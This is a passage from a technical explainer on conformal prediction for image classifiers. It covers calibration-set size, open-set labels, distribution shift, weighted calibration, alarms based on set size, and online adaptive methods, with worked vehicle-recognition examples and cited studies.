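With groups as the chosen functions, each image gets a threshold that adds up contributions from the groups it belongs to. For n calibration images, coverage within each group lies between 1 − α and

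1 − α + number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of all cases)

With four groups, 999 calibration images and a 90% target, a group that makes up 10% of cases has coverage between 90% and 94%. For much richer families of functions, exact coverage is again impossible, but the method can estimate the coverage it achieves. The method's functions depend on the image, not the true label, so it doesn't replace separate thresholds for classes. One of the human trials described later found that equal coverage doesn't ensure equal benefit.

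### The price in calibration images

Each class with its own threshold needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration images, which is 9 at an error rate of 10%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. If a class has fewer, every prediction set includes its label. If ambulances make up 5% of the available images, engineers would have to label about 1,980 randomly chosen images to expect 99 ambulances.

When a class has only the minimum number of calibration images, the threshold is the highest score in the class, so one odd picture can determine it. Vovk advises against letting a typical category fall below about 100 cases. Six vehicle types, two seasons and three sensors make 36 combinations, which would take 3,600 images at 100 each. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that there may never be that many images of rare conditions, and that engineers might do better to train the classifier on the extra data. Better training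 would make the prediction sets smaller, but it would not by itself guarantee coverage for the rare class.

A small calibration set causes trouble even when the data isn't split into groups, because an operator normally uses one threshold from one calibration set, and the long-run coverage of that threshold depends on which images were sampled. With α = 0.10, the Beta distribution that Angelopoulos and Bates give for this coverage is Beta(90, 10) for 99 calibration images and Beta(900, 100) for 999. The table shows the spread for these sizes and for a very small sample.

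| Calibration images | Average coverage | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Middle 95% of outcomes | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 | 69% to 99.7% | 20% |
| 99 | 90% | 3.0 | 83% to 95% | 6% |
| 999 | 90% | 0.95 | 88% to 92% | almost 0 |

The standard guarantee controls only the average coverage across calibration sets. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the lower tail of the coverage distribution determines how often engineers draw a calibration set that gives low coverage.

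Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, object to the common claim that conformal prediction works with calibration sets of any size. They argue that this claim in effect relies on users recalibrating repeatedly with fresh data, whereas a hospital would calibrate once and then treat many patients. They tested this on images of colon tissue with nine possible labels and a 90% coverage target. With 10 calibration images, 19% of the calibrations gave coverage below 85%, close to the 20% that the Beta distribution predicts. These shortfalls disappeared only at 200 images. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) similarly reports that coverage varies more in simulated data when the calibration set shrinks from 1,000 cases to 100.

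An older result of Vovk's partly answers this criticism. He showed that split conformal prediction also gives a guarantee for one fixed calibration set, if engineers accept a small chance of failure and aim for a stricter target. With 99 images and a 90% target, there is a 46% chance that long-run coverage falls below 90%. If the engineers calibrate for 95% instead, that chance drops to about 2.5%, but the sets get longer. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) likewise states that the split method is very unlikely to have an error rate much higher than the nominal one.

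This kind of guarantee doesn't need thousands of calibration images to be useful. With 99 images, the stricter target gives real protection. Kladny and colleagues acknowledge the guarantee but consider it useful only with very large calibration sets. They are clearly right that tiny samples are not enough. With 10 images, the threshold is already the highest score, coverage still has a 35% chance of falling below 90%, and the only stricter setting is to list every label. If a rare class has its own threshold, only the images in that class count toward the size of its calibration set.

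### Objects outside the label list

All these guarantees assume that the true label is on the system's list of possible labels. Any set the six-vehicle system shows for a boat is wrong, even a set of all six labels. If 20% of the objects the system encounters in use belong to none of the six types, and the sets contain the true label for 90% of the rest, total coverage is 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%.

In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied systems that can list only the labels in their existing data. They prove that coverage can fall below the target by as much as the probability that the next object has a new label, and that coverage can't exceed one minus that probability. In one of their examples, the next object has a 50% chance of having a new label, so sets with a 90% target can include the correct label at most 50% of the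 time.

Singh and colleagues send empty sets to a human reviewer as a possible sign of unusual input. But this warning may never appear. The six-label example, for instance, cannot produce an empty set at a 10% error rate.

Xie and colleagues add a "joker" to the prediction set, a symbol that stands for any label not seen before. Their procedure first tests whether the new object could have an unseen label, and includes the joker unless the test rules this out. It then adds the likely known labels. The two steps share the allowed error rate. If the total is 10%, for example, 3% might be for wrongly leaving out the joker and 7% for leaving out the correct label when it is a known one. An operator who sees {truck, joker} could then tell that the object may be something the system has no label for.

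The test is related to the Good–Turing estimate, which biologists use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see belongs to a new species. The estimate is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If 500 labelled images include 15 object types that appear only once, the estimated chance that the next image shows a new type is 15/500, or 3%. This works only if the people who label the images record rare objects under their own names. If they discard everything that doesn't fit the six vehicle types, the data cannot show how often other objects turn up. The guarantee also requires new objects to come from the same source as the old ones, and a vehicle that an army introduces after calibration would not.

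## How coverage fails when conditions change

The coverage proof relies on exchangeability, which makes a new image's hidden score equally likely to take any position among the calibration scores. In the example with 19 calibration images, the new score therefore falls at or below the 18th lowest in 90% of cases.

Suppose engineers collected all 19 images in clear weather, but the operator is looking through haze. Haze blurs a vehicle's outline, so the classifier tends to give the true label a lower softmax value, and the hidden score tends to rank near the top. If it exceeds the 18th score one time in four, coverage is 75%. The system still uses the threshold of 0.85 because the calculation never checks whether the new image resembles the old ones.

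### What can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the calibration data and the data the system is used on. Haze is an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relationship between input and label stays the same. The operator sees more hazy pictures than before, but any given picture is still as likely to show a tank.

In label shift, the class frequencies change but the vehicles within each class look the same. The system described earlier, which covered 57% of ambulances and 97% of other vehicles, had 95% coverage when ambulances made up 5% of the total. If ambulances rise to 30% after a battle, coverage falls to 0.70 × 0.97 + 0.30 × 0.57, or 85%. Mehrtens and colleagues resampled a test set of medical images so that only the class frequencies changed, and the coverage guarantee no longer held. They advise engineers who know the new frequencies to resample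 or reweight the calibration images to match. Separate thresholds for each class also protect against label shift, because 90% coverage within every class gives 90% coverage in any mixture of them.

The link between input and label can change too, which researchers call concept shift. Suppose an army introduces a supply truck that looks like an armoured carrier from above. Pictures that look like a carrier might have shown one nine times out of ten before, but only half the time now. If the new pictures look the same as the old ones, engineers cannot detect this change without new labels. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) notes that covariate and concept shift can occur together.

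An adversary can cause a shift deliberately. Researchers usually study this by making small pixel changes chosen to disrupt the classifier's output as much as possible. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) calibrated on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and attacked the test pictures. Ordinary sets lost their coverage, while larger sets designed to withstand any change up to a fixed size kept it. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) gives a method for calculating how far the coverage of the ordinary, smaller sets could fall under an attack of a given size. Engineers can also attack their own calibration images. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) gives conditions under which this keeps coverage within a chosen tolerance.

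An attacker may prefer to make the prediction sets larger. In an example from *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025), a perturbation adds a second wrong label to a set that still contains the true one. Coverage isn't reduced, but the operator has one more label to rule out.

Guarantees of this kind assume that the attacker changes the input only slightly. A camouflage net or an inflatable tank changes the picture far more, so the guarantees don't cover the kinds of deception an operator is most likely to face.

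### One threshold in clear and hazy weather

Suppose engineers have 1,000 calibration images, 800 clear and 200 hazy, and the resulting threshold covers 94% of clear images and 74% of hazy ones. With the same mix in use, coverage meets the 90% target:

0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.74 = 0.752 + 0.148 = 0.90

Then the season changes, and 80% of the images are hazy:

0.20 × 0.94 + 0.80 × 0.74 = 0.188 + 0.592 = 0.78

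Misses rise from 100 to 220 in every 1,000 images because a larger share of the images are hazy. The system's miss rate for each type of image, clear or hazy, is unchanged. A display that showed 90% coverage in summer would still show 90%.

The weakness on hazy images was there from the start, but average coverage masked it. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar result on a mix of 90% ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 10% corrupted ones. Standard conformal prediction reached 90% coverage overall but fell below that on the pictures where the classifier was least reliable.

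### Weighting the calibration images

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the guarantee when engineers know how the inputs have changed. Each calibration image gets a weight equal to the ratio between how common such images are in use and how common they were in calibration:

w(x) = probability of x in use / probability of x in calibration

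Clear images made up 80% of the calibration data but now make up 20% of the images in use, so each gets a weight of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Hazy images rose from 20% to 80%, so each gets a weight of 0.80/0.20 = 4.

| Weather | Calibration images | Weight of each | Total weight | Images at or below the old threshold | Their weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 0.25 | 200 | 752 | 188 |
| Hazy | 200 | 4 | 800 | 148 | 592 |
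| Both | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 900 | 780 |

The old threshold takes in 900 of the 1,000 images but only 78% of the weight, which matches the coverage calculated above. Weighted conformal prediction raises the threshold to the lowest score q that satisfies:

weight of calibration scores at or below q / (weight of all calibration scores + weight of the new image) ≥ 1 − α

The new image's weight takes the place of the "+ 1" in the ordinary formula. For a new hazy image, the total weight is 1,004, so the scores at or below the threshold need a combined weight of at least 903.6. If 784 clear images and 177 hazy ones score at or below the threshold, their combined weight is 196 + 708 = 904, which is just enough. The threshold can differ slightly for a new clear image because its own weight is only 0.25.

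The proof adapts the rank argument to unequal chances. If the 1,000 calibration images and the new one are mixed in a single pile, with no record of which is new, exchangeability makes each image equally likely to be the new one. After the change in weather, a hazy image is 16 times as likely as a clear one to be the new image, because their weights are 4 and 0.25. The weights therefore give the correct probability that the hidden score is any particular score in the pile.

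Relying heavily on 200 hazy images makes the threshold less stable. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 1,000² / (800 × 0.0625 + 200 × 16) ≈ 308

Coverage therefore varies between calibration sets about as much as it would with 308 ordinary images. The guarantee is still an average. In the example, the new threshold covers 98% of clear calibration images and 88.5% of hazy ones. Separate thresholds for clear and hazy images would guarantee at least 90% coverage in both groups, whatever the mix, and 200 hazy images are enough to set the hazy threshold. Separate thresholds are better when engineers can name the condition in advance and the system can recognise it, while weighting is more useful for changes that don't divide neatly into groups.

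Engineers rarely know the ratio, but they can estimate it from unlabelled images. They train a second classifier to tell calibration images from new ones. If it gives an image a probability p of being new, the image's weight is p/(1 − p). With equal numbers of calibration and new images, a hazy image in the example has p = 0.8, so its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, where the task was to predict a number. They resampled the test data to shift the inputs and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. With a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of the original test cases but only 82.2% of the shifted ones. Weighting with the true ratio raised coverage of the shifted cases to 90.8%, and an estimated ratio raised it to 91.0%.

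Each of those measurements had only five input variables. An image has many thousands of pixel values, which makes the ratio much harder to estimate. If the calibration set contains no hazy images, the method has none to weight more heavily. It also assumes that the link between image and label hasn't changed. Label shift needs different weights, based on class frequencies. Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this approach to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021).

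### A limit on the coverage lost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, asked how much coverage could fall when nobody knows the ratio. In their method, engineers fix the weights in advance, for example by giving recent images more weight than old ones. Each weight wᵢ lies between 0 and 1. If the images are independent of each other, the loss has this limit:

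lost coverage ≤ 2 × Σ w̃ᵢ × dᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution that produced calibration image i and the one that produced the new image. It is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

In the haze example, the probability of a hazy image rises from 20% to 80%, so the distance is 0.6 if nothing else has changed. With equal weights, the upper bound on the coverage loss is 2 × 0.6, or 120 percentage points, which is uninformative because coverage can't fall by more than 100 points. The actual loss was 12 points.

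A sharper version of the bound compares the distributions of the nonconformity scores instead of the images, since many visible changes have little effect on the scores. Suppose the probability of any set of scores differs between clear and hazy images by at most the 20 percentage points seen at the threshold. The distance d between the old and new mixes is then 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. Barber and colleagues also show that 2d − d² can replace 2d for independent cases, so coverage would fall by at most about 23 points, leaving at least 67%. However, the engineers would need labelled images from the new conditions to learn d, and they could use those images to measure coverage directly.

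The bound is more useful for slow change. For example, the newest calibration image might have a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each image, coverage falls by no more than 2 × 0.0001/(1 − 0.99), or 2 percentage points. After a sudden change, the maximum loss is 0.99 raised to the number of calibration images collected since, so the bound does not limit the loss at first, but limits it to about 5 points after 300 new labelled images.

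The bound gives operators a reason to keep the calibration data recent and to expect slight changes to do only slight harm, but it can't show how large a change has been. No one can tell in advance whether coverage will fall or rise, since it can exceed the target if the new cases are easier. A small loss of coverage can matter a great deal when the error rate is low, because a loss of 2 percentage points raises an error rate of 1% to 3%. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for a case from a distribution unlike anything in the data.

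In one experiment, they predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2%, and weighting recent data more heavily raised this to 89.0%. When they shuffled the same records into random order, which makes them exchangeable, the ordinary method covered 89.9%. In another experiment, they used counties in the Eastern time zone, which tend to report early, to predict changes in the US presidential vote in the remaining counties. The ordinary method covered only 74.3% of those remaining counties.

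Engineers can also add a safety margin, r, to the threshold. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) explains that the margin preserves coverage under any change that moves the calibration scores by no more than r. But a margin of 0.14 in the vehicle example would raise the threshold from 0.85 to 0.99, and even the clear picture of a tank would get all six labels. In practice, engineers usually choose the margin by trial on validation data, which loses the guarantee.

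### Coverage measured after a shift

In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) measured the loss of coverage on ImageNet images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog. They calibrated on 300 uncorrupted images with a 90% target, using one minus softmax as the score. The last column shows the average set size when the threshold was right for the corrupted images.

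| Severity of damage | Coverage | Average set size | Coverage with estimated weights | Set size needed for about 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.7% | 2.7 | 84.0% | 10.7 |
| 3 | 58.7% | 3.3 | 71.7% | 80.1 |
| 5 | 29.8% | 3.3 | 48.2% | 338.6 |

At the highest severity, sets with a nominal 90% coverage missed the true label seven times out of ten. Weights from a second classifier, as in the 2019 method, recovered less than a third of the lost coverage at that level. The last column shows that when a classifier can barely recognise the objects, even sets that achieve 90% coverage contain a third of the 1,000 labels, which is too many for an operator to use.

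Correia and Louizos propose another way to choose the weights. The correct label for a new image is unknown, but that label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all the candidate labels. They use these limits to find the calibration weights that minimise the largest possible loss of coverage. The better of their two versions reached coverage of 94.8%, 93.5% and 84.0% at the three severities, with average sets of 29, 123 and 266 labels. They warn that the method can reduce coverage when there is little or no shift, so engineers should check for a shift first. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a different correction that also reached its target on altered ImageNet pictures, again with very large sets.

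Artificial damage may not resemble what happens in the field. iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, contains a natural shift, which *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) attributes to new camera positions and recording dates. Correia and Louizos found 79.6% coverage on these photographs with a 90% target, and estimated weights raised it only to 80.3%. Weighting worked better on the same collection in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026), where ordinary sets fell well short of an 80% target but weighted sets met it on average across 30 trials. The two experiments used different targets and samples of cameras, so they don't settle how reliable weighting is for photographs. Engineers would have to test it on labelled images from places the system has not seen.

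Satellite images vary by region. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated land-use classifiers on one region at a time. Calibrating on data-rich regions, such as Europe and the Americas, gave smaller sets and lower coverage in the worst-served region than calibrating on data-poor regions. Even sets with more than 90% coverage overall fell below 90% in at least one region. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) combined data from five regions and reached 88.6% coverage overall, with a median set size of 7.1 out of 62 labels. Coverage was near or above the 90% target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, but lower in Asia and Europe.

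The largest drop in coverage was on medical records. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models that predict whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. With a 90% target, coverage was between 80% and 98% on data like the calibration data, but between 21% and 25% on a demonstration sample from another source, below the 50% expected from picking one of the two labels at random.

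### When a coverage figure misleads

Coverage can stay high after a shift because the prediction sets are too large to help the operator. In *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues (2026) calibrated a terrain classifier for search-and-rescue robots on simulated images and tested it on photographs of a physical version of the same arena. Coverage was 100% on both the simulated and the real images, with ordinary and with weighted conformal prediction, because every set contained all five labels.

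The classifier's overconfidence, not the shift, caused the sets to include every label. The classifier put almost all its probability on one label but was right only about 60% of the time. The calibration used APS scores, which are running totals of softmax values, and 87% of them were almost exactly 1. The threshold was therefore also 1, so it excluded no labels. Temperature scaling spread the scores out. With a 90% target, the sets then averaged four labels and covered 86.2% of simulated terrain patches and 93.0% of real ones. An online method, which adjusts the threshold during use, covered 90.7% of the real patches with sets that averaged 3.5 labels.

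The robots' second model, which marks regions of an image, labelled only 1.0% of the pixels in the real arena, down from 6.0% in simulation. On the pixels it labelled, its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 98.5% and its expected calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.035. This apparent improvement leaves out the parts of the scene that the model didn't label, where a victim might be lying.

Liu and Mohanty (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Test-Time Uncertainty in Vision Foundation Models*, tested two models on KITTI, a collection of driving scenes, in normal and bad weather. For the model that labels pixels, they define "coverage" as the share of pixels for which the model gave an answer, right or wrong. Coverage was 89.8% in normal weather and 89.7% in bad weather, with a 90% target. Because a model that confidently mislabelled every pixel could score just as well, these figures are not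 evidence that prediction sets remain reliable in bad weather.

For the object-detection model, coverage is closer to its usual meaning. An object counts as covered if the system keeps a box that has the right label and overlaps the object enough. With a 90% target, the basic version covered 67.2% of objects in normal weather and 65.3% in bad weather, so most of the shortfall existed before the weather changed. Raising the target to 95% lifted normal-weather coverage only to 70.4%, probably because the detector had drawn no suitable box around many of the objects, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

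### Growing sets as an alarm

A system that can't maintain its coverage may still be able to warn the operator. *Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction* (Bhattacharjee and Jung, 2024) suggests monitoring the average size of the prediction sets. Engineers record this average during calibration, and if it rises well above that level in use, the system reports that conditions have changed. The check requires no labels and so little computation that it could run on board a satellite.

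A test of the idea used EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures in ten land-use classes, with 3,120 calibration images and APS scores. The table shows the average set size at a 10% error rate for three of the four networks tested, with increasing amounts of random noise. Averages below 1 mean that some sets were empty.

| Noise level | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
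| 1 | 3.22 | 1.21 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 5.71 | 1.71 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 6.39 | 1.74 | 0.91 |

The alarm would work for ResNet50, whose sets tripled in size at the lowest noise level. As the noise increased, ResNet50 spread its softmax values over more labels, so each set needed more labels to reach the threshold. InceptionV3 kept putting nearly all its probability on one label, so its sets stayed small. DenseNet161, the fourth network, behaved much like InceptionV3. Bhattacharjee and Jung conclude that anyone who wants this alarm should choose a network that becomes uncertain under noise.

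An operator gets no warning when the model is confidently wrong. If haze makes a supply truck look like a tank and the classifier gives "tank" 0.93, the set is {tank}, the same set that a clear picture of a real tank could produce. A single label normally suggests an easy case, so the operator may check it less carefully than a longer set.

The satellite experiment measured only set sizes under noise, so it doesn't show how often InceptionV3's short sets were wrong. The later ImageNet results provide some evidence. Between severity 3 and severity 5, coverage fell from 58.7% to 29.8%, while the average set size stayed at 3.3. An alarm based on set size would have missed this further drop. Set size doesn't reliably track severity even in a network whose set sizes respond to noise. With another kind of noise, ResNet50's average set size fell from 6.6 labels to 5.1 at the highest level.

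A classifier trained to tell new images from calibration images could serve as a different alarm, but it may react to harmless changes. Argüello Ron and colleagues trained one that separated simulated images from real ones almost perfectly, using only the average and spread of their colours. Yet the terrain classifier's accuracy had dropped only from 60.4% to 58.1%.

Both alarms are useful prompts to investigate, provided that engineers first test them on labelled images from difficult conditions. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that coverage has held. Engineers can check coverage directly by labelling a sample of recent images and counting the misses. In the haze example, 100 such images would contain about 22 misses instead of 10. A system that still had 90% coverage would produce 22 or more misses in fewer than one in a thousand such samples.

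## Methods that adjust the sets during use

If engineers learn the true labels of recent images, they can use them to correct the sets as well as to check coverage. Online conformal prediction adjusts the sets after every case, making later sets longer if the current one missed the true label and slightly shorter if it included it. Unlike weighting, this method needs no estimate of how the images have changed.

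Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the version on which most later work builds, adaptive conformal inference. The system keeps a working error rate, αₜ, and uses it in place of the fixed α when it sets the threshold for case t. Once the true label arrives, it updates the rate:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ (gamma) is the step size. With a target error rate of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05, a miss changes the working rate by 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = −0.045, and a hit changes it by 0.05 × 0.10 = +0.005. One miss cancels nine hits, so the working rate stays level only if the sets miss one case in ten.

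The table follows the vehicle system, with its 19 calibration scores, as haze sets in.

| Case | Working error rate | Threshold | Lowest softmax value admitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Hit |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Miss |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.94 | 0.06 | Miss |
| 4 | 0.015 | none | 0 | Hit |
| 5 | 0.020 | none | 0 | Hit |
| 10 | 0.045 | none | 0 | Hit |
| 11 | 0.050 | 0.94 | 0.06 | Hit |

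After two misses in a row, the working rate is so low that the system lists all six labels for the next seven images. Those sets must contain the true label, so the rate rises by 0.005 after each image until the system can exclude labels again. With more calibration images, the thresholds would change more gradually. Gibbs and Candès also advise re-estimating the scores regularly from recent data.

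Many later methods update the threshold itself instead of the error rate:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(errₜ − α)

The sign is reversed because a higher threshold admits more labels, and η (eta) is now the step size.

### The long-run guarantee

Adding up the updates to the working rate over T cases gives:

αₜ after T cases = α₁ + γ × Σ(α − errₜ)

Rearranging this gives the gap between the actual share of misses and the target:

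share of misses − α = (α₁ − final working rate) / (γT)

The gap can be large only if the working rate has moved a long way, and there are limits to how far it can move. If it falls below 0, the system lists every label, so the next case is a hit and the rate rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next case is a miss and the rate falls. Each update changes the rate by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Therefore:

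|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

For 1,000 cases, a starting rate of 0.10 and a step size of 0.05, the limit is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so coverage over those cases is within 1.9 percentage points of 90%. The limit is tighter below 90% than above it, because the working rate can fall by at most 0.15 from its starting point but can rise by up to 0.95. The 1,000 cases therefore include between 81 and 103 misses.

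This is long-run coverage, an average over time. The proof makes no assumption about where the images come from, so the guarantee holds through haze, new sensors and even if an adversary chooses the images. Like the earlier guarantees, it still requires the true label to be on the system's list of possible labels. If 20% of the objects were boats, which are not on the list, misses would lower the working rate faster than hits could raise it, until the vehicle system listed all six labels for every image.

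Gibbs and Candès tested the method by predicting the size of daily moves in share prices. They used a step size of 0.005 and a coverage target of 90%. They examined 12 stocks and presented results for four for which fixed conformal sets had clearly failed. For those four, the adaptive sets' coverage over 500-day windows stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. The fixed sets failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

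### Useless sets and clusters of misses

A system could achieve 90% coverage on any sequence of vehicles without examining the images, by listing all six labels for nine images out of ten and showing an empty set for the tenth. Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* that such a system satisfies the long-run bound, and they use another measure, regret, to rule it out.

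Regret is a method's total loss minus the loss of the best single threshold that anyone could have chosen in hindsight. If the true label's score is s and the threshold is q, the loss is:

(1 − α)(s − q) if the threshold is too low, or α(q − s) if it is too high

With α = 0.10, a threshold that is 0.2 too low gives a loss of 0.18, and one that is 0.2 too high gives a loss of 0.02. The system that alternates between full and empty sets always has an extreme threshold, and on some simple data its regret grows in proportion to the number of cases. With a well-chosen step size, the regret of adaptive conformal inference grows only with the square root of that number. Neither low regret nor good coverage guarantees the other, so researchers have to prove both.

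A long-run average can also hide a cluster of misses just after conditions change. With a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by only 0.0045, so a system that starts at 0.10 could miss 23 images in a row before it had to list every label. Over 10,000 images, those misses would lower average coverage by less than a quarter of a percentage point, even though they could be the day's most important images for an operator whose unit has just moved into fog.

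El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, measured how long such periods last in simulated forecast errors. They made the average error jump by up to four standard deviations and tracked coverage over the latest 100 cases. After jumps of one standard deviation or more, coverage that fell below 89% took roughly 80 to 110 cases to recover, even when the system learned each answer immediately. A 100-case average lags behind current coverage, so the sets themselves may have recovered sooner.

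### Running several step sizes together

A larger step size shortens these clusters but makes the sets less stable. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, showed both effects on 500 simulated errors, each closely related to the one before. With a 90% target, coverage was 72.6% without updates to the error rate, 90% with a step size of 0.01 and 92% with 0.05. But large steps often produced infinite intervals, the numerical equivalent of a set that lists every label. Zaffran and colleagues also calculate that when nothing is changing, updating with a step size of 0.05 makes the intervals 3.38% longer on average, for normally distributed errors and a 99% target.

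The best step size depends on how fast conditions change, which engineers rarely know. Zaffran and colleagues therefore run several copies of the method, each with its own step size, and combine their working rates, giving more weight to copies that have performed better so far.

Gibbs and Candès (2022), in the later paper *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, object that this weighting counts old cases about as heavily as recent ones. Their version runs eight copies of the adjustment method, each with a different step size from 0.001 to 0.128, and favours those that have performed best recently. After each case, it reduces each copy's weight according to its loss, then gives every copy a small share of the total weight so that none is permanently excluded.

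A comparison of the two methods used simulated data in which the changes were small at first, then 20 times larger, then small again. The earlier method was slow to raise its step size when the changes grew, and never lowered it afterwards. The newer method adjusted its step size both times. It was slightly less accurate on data that didn't change, and its average coverage can miss the target by a small amount unless its settings shrink towards zero over time.

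The newer method's guarantee applies to stretches of a length that engineers choose in advance (500 cases in the experiments). Bhatnagar and colleagues wanted a guarantee that held for every length at once, to handle both brief changes, such as a passing cloud, and long ones, such as a change of season. Their method starts a new copy of the updater at every case and runs it for a time proportional to the largest power of two that divides the case number. A copy that starts at case 64 therefore runs 64 times as long as one that starts at case 63. Old conditions have little influence on new copies, so these can adapt quickly when conditions change.

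In tests on time series and on image classification under distribution shift, this method gave smaller sets and better coverage over short windows than earlier methods. However, its guarantee for short windows only limits regret, so coverage within any one window can still fall below 90%.

### Anticipating the next error

All the updates so far respond only after a miss. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, extend them using PID control, a standard engineering technique for keeping a quantity, such as the temperature of a room, near a target. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. Their update has three corresponding terms:

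qₜ₊₁ = forecast + η(errₜ − α) + r(Σ(errᵢ − α))

The middle term is the proportional part, which makes the ordinary adjustment after the latest hit or miss. The last term is the integral part, which depends on the gap between the total number of misses so far and the target. The function r, based by default on the tangent, makes the correction much stronger as this gap grows in either direction. A second model that forecasts the next score replaces the derivative part. If images become harder to classify every evening, this model could raise the threshold before the first evening miss.

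A forecast helps only when conditions follow a pattern, so it might predict dusk but not unexpected fog. Engineers also have to choose the forecasting model and the strength of each correction. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several PID controllers, much as the earlier methods combined several step sizes.

### Smaller steps for steadier sets

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that the sets never stabilize if the step size is fixed, even when the classifier doesn't change and the images all come independently from the same source. The chance that the next set will contain the true label keeps returning to both 0% and 100%, however long the system runs.

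Their remedy is to shrink the step size over time. In their experiments, the step size at case t was t to the power of −0.6, so it fell from 1 at the first case to 0.016 at the 1,000th and 0.004 at the 10,000th. If conditions are stable, the threshold then converges on the value that gives 90% coverage.

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared a shrinking step size with a fixed one of 0.05 on 45,000 ImageNet photographs in random order. They used another 5,000 photographs to estimate the coverage of each successive threshold. That coverage kept swinging with the fixed step size but stayed close to 90% with the shrinking one. Long-run coverage was almost the same for both. Over windows of 1,000 images, coverage looked steadier with the fixed step size, because that method responded to a chance run of misses with very large sets that were certain to include the true label. A buyer who compared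 systems only by their coverage over such windows could choose the less stable one.

Small steps make the system slow to recover from a real change. At the 10,000th case, a miss raises the threshold by only 0.0036, so raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 takes about 28 misses in a row. Small steps also weaken the long-run guarantee. For scores between 0 and 1, coverage after 1,000 cases could differ from the target by up to 12.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 when the fixed step size of 0.05 applies to the threshold.

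Engineers can increase the step size again when coverage drops, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the long-run guarantee still holds if engineers don't do this too often. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) uses coverage errors over blocks of cases to detect a shift. The method looks for the largest deviation rather than measuring from one fixed starting point, because errors measured that way can cancel out when conditions swing back and forth, and the shift can be missed.

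### How tight the long-run guarantee should be

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that some conflict between a tight long-run average and steady sets is unavoidable. An ideal system with exactly a 90% chance of including the true label on every independent image would average 100 misses over 1,000 images, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.10 × 0.90), or about 9.5. By chance alone, it would have more than 103 misses, the maximum in the earlier example, over a third of the time. To guarantee no more than 103, a method has to make some sets longer than they should be.

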